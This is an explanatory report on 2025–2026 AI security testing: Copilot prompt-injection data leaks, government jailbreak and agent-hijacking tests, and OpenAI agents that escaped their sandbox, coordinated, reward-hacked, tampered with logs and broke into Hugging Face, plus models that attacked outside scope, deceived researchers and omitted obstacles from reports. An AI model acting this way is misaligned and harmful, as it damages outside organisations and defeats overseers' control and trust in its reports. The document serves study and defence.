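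These sums are small for difficult work. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. A security company can justify that time because a famous discovery brings in customers, and Aim's report recommends the company's own product as a defence. Such companies therefore have a reason to stress how new and severe their findings are, but in this case Microsoft confirmed the fault and rated it critical.

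ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft paid more than $17 million in bounties in one year, compared with Google's $11.8 million, and has since extended its programme to all its products and to third-party code that affects them. Those totals cover every kind of software, so they don't show how much either company spends on AI faults.

Microsoft has also invited attacks through a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people tried to get past defences against prompt injection, and it published the resulting 370,000-plus prompts. A contest like this can test a chosen defence thoroughly, but participants wouldn't have found a Teams service on a list of approved image sites. Researchers seeking a bounty are freer to look for weaknesses the vendor hasn't considered.

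### What counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft counts a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. An email that makes Copilot write its summary in rhyme wouldn't qualify. A hidden instruction that adds a false payment deadline to a summary is harder to classify, because the user may lose money even though no data leaks and Copilot takes no action.

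Google also bases its bounty for Chrome's agent on impact, rewarding serious breaches of the security boundaries. In Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers, the harm is the model's answer itself, so researchers don't need to show that data leaked or a permission failed.

A rule based on impact spares a vendor from investigating every odd answer, but it gives researchers less reason to report a partial attack. One researcher might find a reliable way to make an assistant follow instructions in a stranger's email but no way to get data out, while another finds a way to get data out but no way to control the model. Neither has demonstrated a leak, but a criminal who learned of both methods could cause one. Vendors would do well to pay something for a well-documented partial attack.

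### SearchLeak, a year later

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-42824. Its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), states that nobody had exploited the fault, that Microsoft had already fixed it and that customers didn't need to act. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, describes how the firm found the fault. Once the victim clicked one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address, the attacker could obtain material such as email titles, security codes, meeting details and company files.

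Three protections failed in turn:

- **Separating a search from a command.** Copilot's search page accepted a search term from the link and treated it as an instruction from the user.
- **Cleaning the answer.** Copilot made dangerous formatting harmless only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the attacker's image.
- **Restricting where images come from.** The list of approved sites included Bing, which has an image-search feature that fetches pictures from any address it receives.

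Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but the flaw's CVSS score was 6.5, which The Next Web points out is only medium. The score differs from NIST's 7.5 for EchoLeak solely because SearchLeak needed a click. Microsoft had given EchoLeak 9.3, partly because it judged that the attack crossed into another security zone. It didn't judge SearchLeak the same way, although both attacks used a Microsoft service to carry data to an outsider. The drop from 9.3 to 6.5 therefore doesn't measure how much less data was at risk.

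The resemblance between the attacks matters more than their scores. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that when it receives a report, it also looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class of fault. Eleven months later it disclosed another attack that ended at an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. Varonis had used the same trick with links in Reprompt, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it worked on the business version too.

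A regression test for EchoLeak that checked only the Teams service would have passed while the Bing route was open. A broader test could plant a made-up secret, as the RAMPART test for the email assistant does, and fail if the secret reached any server outside Microsoft. To catch SearchLeak, it would also have to record the browser's requests while the answer was still arriving.

### What a late discovery says about earlier tests

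EchoLeak shows that Microsoft's safeguards and tests left a serious attack route open, but not that the testers were careless. Microsoft hasn't published which tests it ran on this part of Copilot, so outsiders can't tell whether its red team missed the route, never had it in scope, or reported a weakness that someone else decided to accept. The fault may also have been introduced after Copilot's first release, since Microsoft changes the service continuously and there is no public version number that would date the fault.

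Every detector misses some injections, and Microsoft advises organisations to assume that injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it. The gap in the link filter is harder to excuse, because Markdown's ways of writing links are publicly documented and an ordinary automated test could have tried each one. Microsoft already knew about the danger because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported an earlier leak through Markdown images, but its engineers didn't cover every form of it.

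The number of faults outsiders find is a poor measure of a product's quality. Suppose one assistant has 40 serious faults and researchers find 10 percent of them, while another has 10 and researchers find 80 percent. The public would see four faults in the first and eight in the second, so the safer product would look twice as bad. Popular products with generous bounties also attract more researchers, while a product that nobody examines may have no reported faults.

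A vendor's response to a fault is more informative, because outsiders can compare advisories to see how long a repair took, whether it held, and whether a similar fault turned up elsewhere. Microsoft could make its advisories much more useful for this by stating whether its tests had covered the affected route and which new test now covers it.

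## US and UK government tests before release

Government testers can start before release and with much better access than the researchers who found EchoLeak, who attacked a finished product from outside. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Both focus on dangers to national security and public safety, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Developers take part voluntarily.

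### How the institutes get access

The UK's AISI says it began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to new models before and after release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

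How much the testers can find depends on what the company gives them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe the companies giving testers far more than any customer gets. The table combines the two accounts.

| | Ordinary outside researcher | Government tester in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
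| Version of the model | The product on sale | Versions with full, partial or no safeguards, and prototypes of new safeguards |
| Feedback on an attack | An answer or a refusal | Anthropic's classifier scores; the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors |
| Documents | Whatever the company publishes | Safeguard designs and detailed rules on prohibited content |
| Account bans | Apply as usual | Switched off by OpenAI |

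Seeing a classifier's scores makes a large difference to testers because the scores show which failed attacks came close, as output probabilities did for Google's automated attackers. Access to the unprotected version also helps, because a refusal from the finished product doesn't show whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or has it but doesn't output it.

The 2025 tests had no single deadline. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers at critical times. A rushed test can underestimate a model's abilities. AISI reported in 2026 that the abilities it measured in AI agents changed when it raised the usual limits on computing power.

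The testers report faults to the company, which repairs them. None of the public announcements states who makes the final decision on publication. In September 2025 the companies supplied the details in their own posts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are short notices that refer readers to those posts, so most public knowledge of the tests comes from the companies whose products the institutes tested.

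### Taking over ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version, so the main finding seems to concern a product people could already use.

CAISI found two new conventional security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The team at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities impossible to exploit, but it got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. It also used ChatGPT agent itself to help look for the vulnerabilities.

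Like EchoLeak, the attack needed both conventional faults and prompt injection, and CAISI's team had experts in both.

The team ran the whole attack, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. Five successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 24 to 76 percent, and 50 in a hundred with about 40 to 60 percent, but the fault would be serious in either case.

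OpenAI says it repaired the faults within one business day of the report, whereas Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. Part of the difference may be that CAISI was already working with OpenAI, while Aim Security reported EchoLeak from outside Microsoft. OpenAI doesn't describe what it changed or say whether CAISI attacked the repaired version.

### Jailbreaks against the biological safeguards

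UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different prohibited requests. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again.

The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some and corrected its policy enforcement in response to others. It also retrained parts of its classifiers. Tests of the whole product were especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that let harmful material go in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed these faults.

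OpenAI published no attack success rate for this work, and what it reported was closer to a measure of the effort an attack required. According to OpenAI, by the end of the work, a universal jailbreak that evaded the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques, and the tester triggered many moderation flags while developing it. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing it.

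That argument is reasonable for one person with one account, but weaker for a group that spreads its attempts across many accounts. Once somebody has finished a universal jailbreak, people who copy it don't set off the flags that its developer did. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems", so even strong safeguards need repeated testing.

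Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some attacks used false annotations to get past the classifiers, and others disguised a harmful request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic writes that it patched the vulnerability to false annotations and used the other attacks to improve detection.

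One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying weakness, rather than just block that attack. CISA asks manufacturers for this kind of repair. The testers found another jailbreak with an automated system they built to improve a weaker attack step by step. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

Anthropic's list is good evidence that government testers found weaknesses its own staff had missed or not yet fixed. But Anthropic gives no success rates, number of attempts or repair times, so readers can't use the list to judge how well the classifiers worked afterwards.

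### New agreements and an unpublished framework

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement doesn't name Apple. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

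Microsoft made a separate agreement with UK AISI. It covers high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

An executive order followed on 2 June. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for a model's cyber abilities, in consultation with other agencies. If a model reaches the threshold, a developer that has joined the scheme gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order explicitly gives no authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary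 review of new models* (2026).

The White House finished the detailed framework on 3 August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework and obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these records revealed it only "very partly".

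Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the voluntary arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He also asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, which are most of the models available for it to test. UK AISI has since published results on a newer OpenAI model with its safeguards disabled, presumably with OpenAI's help, so any such restriction can't be complete.

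CAISI has become less stable. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The center had stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the news agency that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

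### GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026 and published its findings on 28 September. The test was a simulated security exercise in which only some systems were within the model's permitted scope. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block attacks, were off.

Astra sometimes carried out a supply chain attack that nobody had requested, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects. No real project received the code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

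| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Both non-zero rates are consistent with 48 runs per model, with Astra completing 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol completing three. If each model did have 48 runs, the gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's rate of zero would be much less certain, because a model with a true rate of 6 percent would still complete no attacks in 48 runs about one time in twenty.

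Unclear instructions explain only some of the behaviour. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request for permission is therefore a weak safeguard unless something prevents the model from acting until a person answers.

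The 29.2 percent describes the model under test conditions, and customers buy a product with more protection. For the same task, the rate in the finished product would be roughly

rate of attacks without safeguards × share of those attacks that the safeguards miss

If the safeguards missed a hypothetical 5 percent, the rate would fall from 29.2 to about 1.5 percent. Finding the real miss rate would take another test with the safeguards on. The 29.2 percent would also change with the task. For example, a request to book a flight is unlikely to lead Astra to attack a software project. OpenAI reports that in browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. That doesn't contradict UK AISI's result, because a model can be more careful with office files and less careful in a hacking exercise.

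The result is also uncertain because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently, which UK AISI considers the main limitation. Astra might have attacked more freely because nothing real was at stake, or held back because it suspected a test. UK AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

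Testing without safeguards is still useful. OpenAI says UK AISI disabled the classifiers in another cyber test to measure the model's underlying capability. The results also show how much depends on the safeguards, which the 2025 testers repeatedly bypassed, and give some advance warning of what models without dependable safeguards may be able to do. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its protections, and AISI found that two recent ones matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

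In a later test, UK AISI assigned the models to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. It published the results on 1 December. The models had no internet access in this test; earlier in the year, one of the institute's own tests had reached real people and organisations. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent.

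Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons a real attack would be harder. The safeguards were off, no security staff responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a team with only a few days before a release would have little time to find such a mistake, fix it and test again.

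This result is most directly useful to people who defend networks, and much less useful to businesses choosing an AI assistant. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### Arguments over voluntary testing

Supporters of these tests first cite government expertise. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argues that tests for national security risks need knowledge "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. A company can hire biologists and hackers, but it can't normally give them classified information about what hostile states are attempting. The institutes also receive confidential designs that a vendor would hesitate to show a rival or a customer, and their staff's pay doesn't depend on whether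 a product launches on time.

A government test center is free from sales pressure but may still face political pressure. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the government could alter or mute the American center's findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more influence and money. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns of the opposite danger, that the government could use its role in selecting trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with.

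The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. These would take extra time, but the centres it names already have secure facilities and defence contracts. This would make the process more reliable without publishing secrets, though the public would still have to trust assessments it can't check.

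Keeping a working attack secret is easy to justify, but the American center could publish which products it tested, for how long, with which safeguards on, and how many serious faults remained at release, without helping an attacker. UK AISI's publications show that a government tester can release unfavourable results and still get access to a company's later models. Astra's system card also included the institute's findings, although OpenAI's launch announcement left them out, as the security firm Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

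The narrow scope matters most to ordinary customers, because a model that withstands every biological jailbreak may still give harmful advice to someone in crisis or leak a company's email through an image link. The ChatGPT agent test shows that the institutes can examine a whole product for ordinary security faults, but OpenAI called that work "a preliminary step". With $10 million a year, the American center could do the same for at most a few of the thousands of AI products and features that large vendors release.

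Participation is voluntary, so a developer can decline, or offer a short test with little access. Defenders of voluntary testing can argue that cooperation produced the 2025 results, since engineers who share classifier scores and meet testers every week give them more help than a law could easily specify. A law could still require a test and leave the deeper work to voluntary agreement. In June 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI tests of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

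Neither institute can stop a release. UK AISI tested Astra before launch, but OpenAI decided whether to sell it and did not need government testers to agree. Its decision may have been reasonable, given the safeguards on the finished product. Changing this in the United States would take an act of Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what form their work on AI would take.

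## OpenAI's Astra models and the tests that went wrong in 2026

Like UK AISI, OpenAI runs some tests of its models with their cyber safeguards off. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests, which measured hacking ability, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted. It then shelved the next version because of that version's behavior in internal tests.

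### How OpenAI meant to contain its agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI writes that two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with full safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents.

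Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. Agents got software packages from an internal store, which fetched them from outside. Some other research work also had access to web pages through a controlled cache. A monitoring tool alerted security staff to unusual network activity.

The store was the weak point because many sandboxes could reach it with a shared login and it could contact the outside world. Agents used the login to leave notes for one another in the store. They also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the store's software and used them to send requests to the internet. This was server-side request forgery, the same class of fault that Microsoft's red team found in a video application.

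Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed. They used these credentials and vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and to download four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists four other services as victims. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

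### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
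| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store | Staff found that agents had administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after cyber tests resumed | OpenAI didn't stop the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and, on 20 July, to connect its agents with the break-in |

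Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models nine days after it began, partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the break-in. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of them.

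The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because staff let a test keep running even though they knew that its agents were scanning the internal network and had built a message board. After the store failed in July, staff closed the holes they had found and restarted the tests with the same kind of agents. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board's significance at that point.

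Staff seem to have treated the July failure as an ordinary software fault, although it was also a warning about the models' behaviour. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

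### Why the agents kept attacking

OpenAI attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them work longer.

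Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the interface did not let it set the time. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time there and received its reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, investigated separately. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), beSpacific's repost of METR's account. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, published by noze, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack.

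The investigators and OpenAI give different accounts of why the agents broke out. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. If so, their main reason to break out was to learn how the scorer worked, and hiding the answers better would not have removed that reason.

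According to noze, the investigators found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. At least one agent declined to take part after identifying the activity as malicious.

OpenAI asked the investigators to cover 7 to 13 July, so they concentrated on the week of the attack. For May and June, when OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack, most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

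### Reviewing a test environment like a product

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the break-in. In preliminary experiments, adding a product's standing instructions and surrounding software made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging for customers, but OpenAI got them after it knew what the attack looked like. They also don't solve the problem of testing, because a test of hacking ability has to run without the filters that block hacking. The test environment has to provide that protection instead.

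A test environment therefore needs at least as thorough a design review as the email assistant received. The threat model should name the agent itself as a possible attacker, along with every other agent running at the same time. The permissions review should cover each service an agent can reach and everything that service can reach in turn. Applied to the package store, that review would have raised three questions:

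- Can the store contact the internet if someone misuses it?
- Can one agent leave something there that another will read?
- If the store fails, what else keeps an agent inside?

EchoLeak involved a similar mistake, since Copilot's list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would pass a request to an outsider. OpenAI writes that its earlier controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time and had to leave room for useful research. That is fair, but its agents had already used the store to reach the internet in May.

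The test tasks need review too. Agents given impossible tasks did most of the probing, so removing those tasks, or letting agents report that they couldn't finish, would have reduced the pressure to cheat.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the first changes. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, with network controls designed so that one compromised service is not enough to reach the internet. Monitors examine the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as Sol when it is trained or tested with tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. That rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing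 cost of the work it covers.

These changes didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had AI red-team agents attack its research environment. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".

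OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, this time without internet access for its most advanced models. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood also reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

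By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the problem extended well beyond Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Other cases involved the security firm Irregular and UK AISI, one of whose own tests reached real people and organisations. OpenAI describes those cases as separate from the July attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

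### From a test result to a release

OpenAI decides how to handle dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Critical is the higher of its two cyber thresholds. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model reaches it in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
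- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

Reaching the threshold doesn't forbid a release. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), reaching it requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI therefore uses a test result to decide first whether the model has the dangerous ability, then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

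The first judgement on Astra took about four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It immediately extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain results, because waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

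No single score could show whether Astra had reached the Critical level, because words such as "many" and "hardened" in the level's definition need interpretation. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known vulnerabilities, but its training data may have included those vulnerabilities. OpenAI then built a test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built complete attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

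The second judgement was that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to deal with the requests Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test for a repeat of what happened in July. It placed honeypots, tempting targets that a model should leave alone, around the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests in its post. UK AISI later saw Astra attack simulated software projects outside its permitted scope, so the result didn't hold in every setting.

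OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, assesses a model's abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leadership. The people who decide therefore work for the company that profits from a release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process and is the only check in it from outside management.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. It warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A customer using ChatGPT might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through another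 company's software would stop.

### The shelved model and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a milder explanation from OpenAI, which wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" or with how it told users what work it had done.

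The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have depended on how reliably the model used its abilities within the limits people set. The Critical threshold doesn't explain the decision, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached it and was on sale, and GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI also rates Critical, came out in October. OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark for this kind of reliability, so its leaders had to use their own judgement. They could therefore act on a problem the thresholds didn't cover, but they could also have released the model.

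OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's system card again places the model at the Critical cyber level, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a test on recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It couldn't solve the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests and accepted that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

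GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released publicly at its High level for self-improvement, the ability to help make AI systems better. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI examined the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strongly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

However, GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, more often failed to mention obstacles when they reported on their work. In early tests, they were also easier to persuade to break their rules than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse and is investigating the omissions. A lack of honesty in reporting was one of the two weaknesses OpenAI had cited for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model met a standard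 that the older one failed or whether OpenAI accepted a similar weakness the second time.

### Did the gate work?

There is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can change its plans. The company delayed a large training run, restricted Astra's most distinctive functions and abandoned the release of a flagship model while competing closely with Anthropic. It also published a detailed account of its failures, including the decision to let the June test continue.

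But these release decisions couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because they control only what reaches customers, and the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released to them. The Critical rules did cover development, but OpenAI hadn't yet placed any model at that level. The July attack, as OpenAI describes it, comes close to the second definition of Critical, because the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments" without human direction. OpenAI could answer that the threshold concerns what one model can do, while hundreds of agents did this together, using credentials that people had left exposed. A rule that applies only after a model has proved its ability can still come too late, because the model may prove it by attacking another company.

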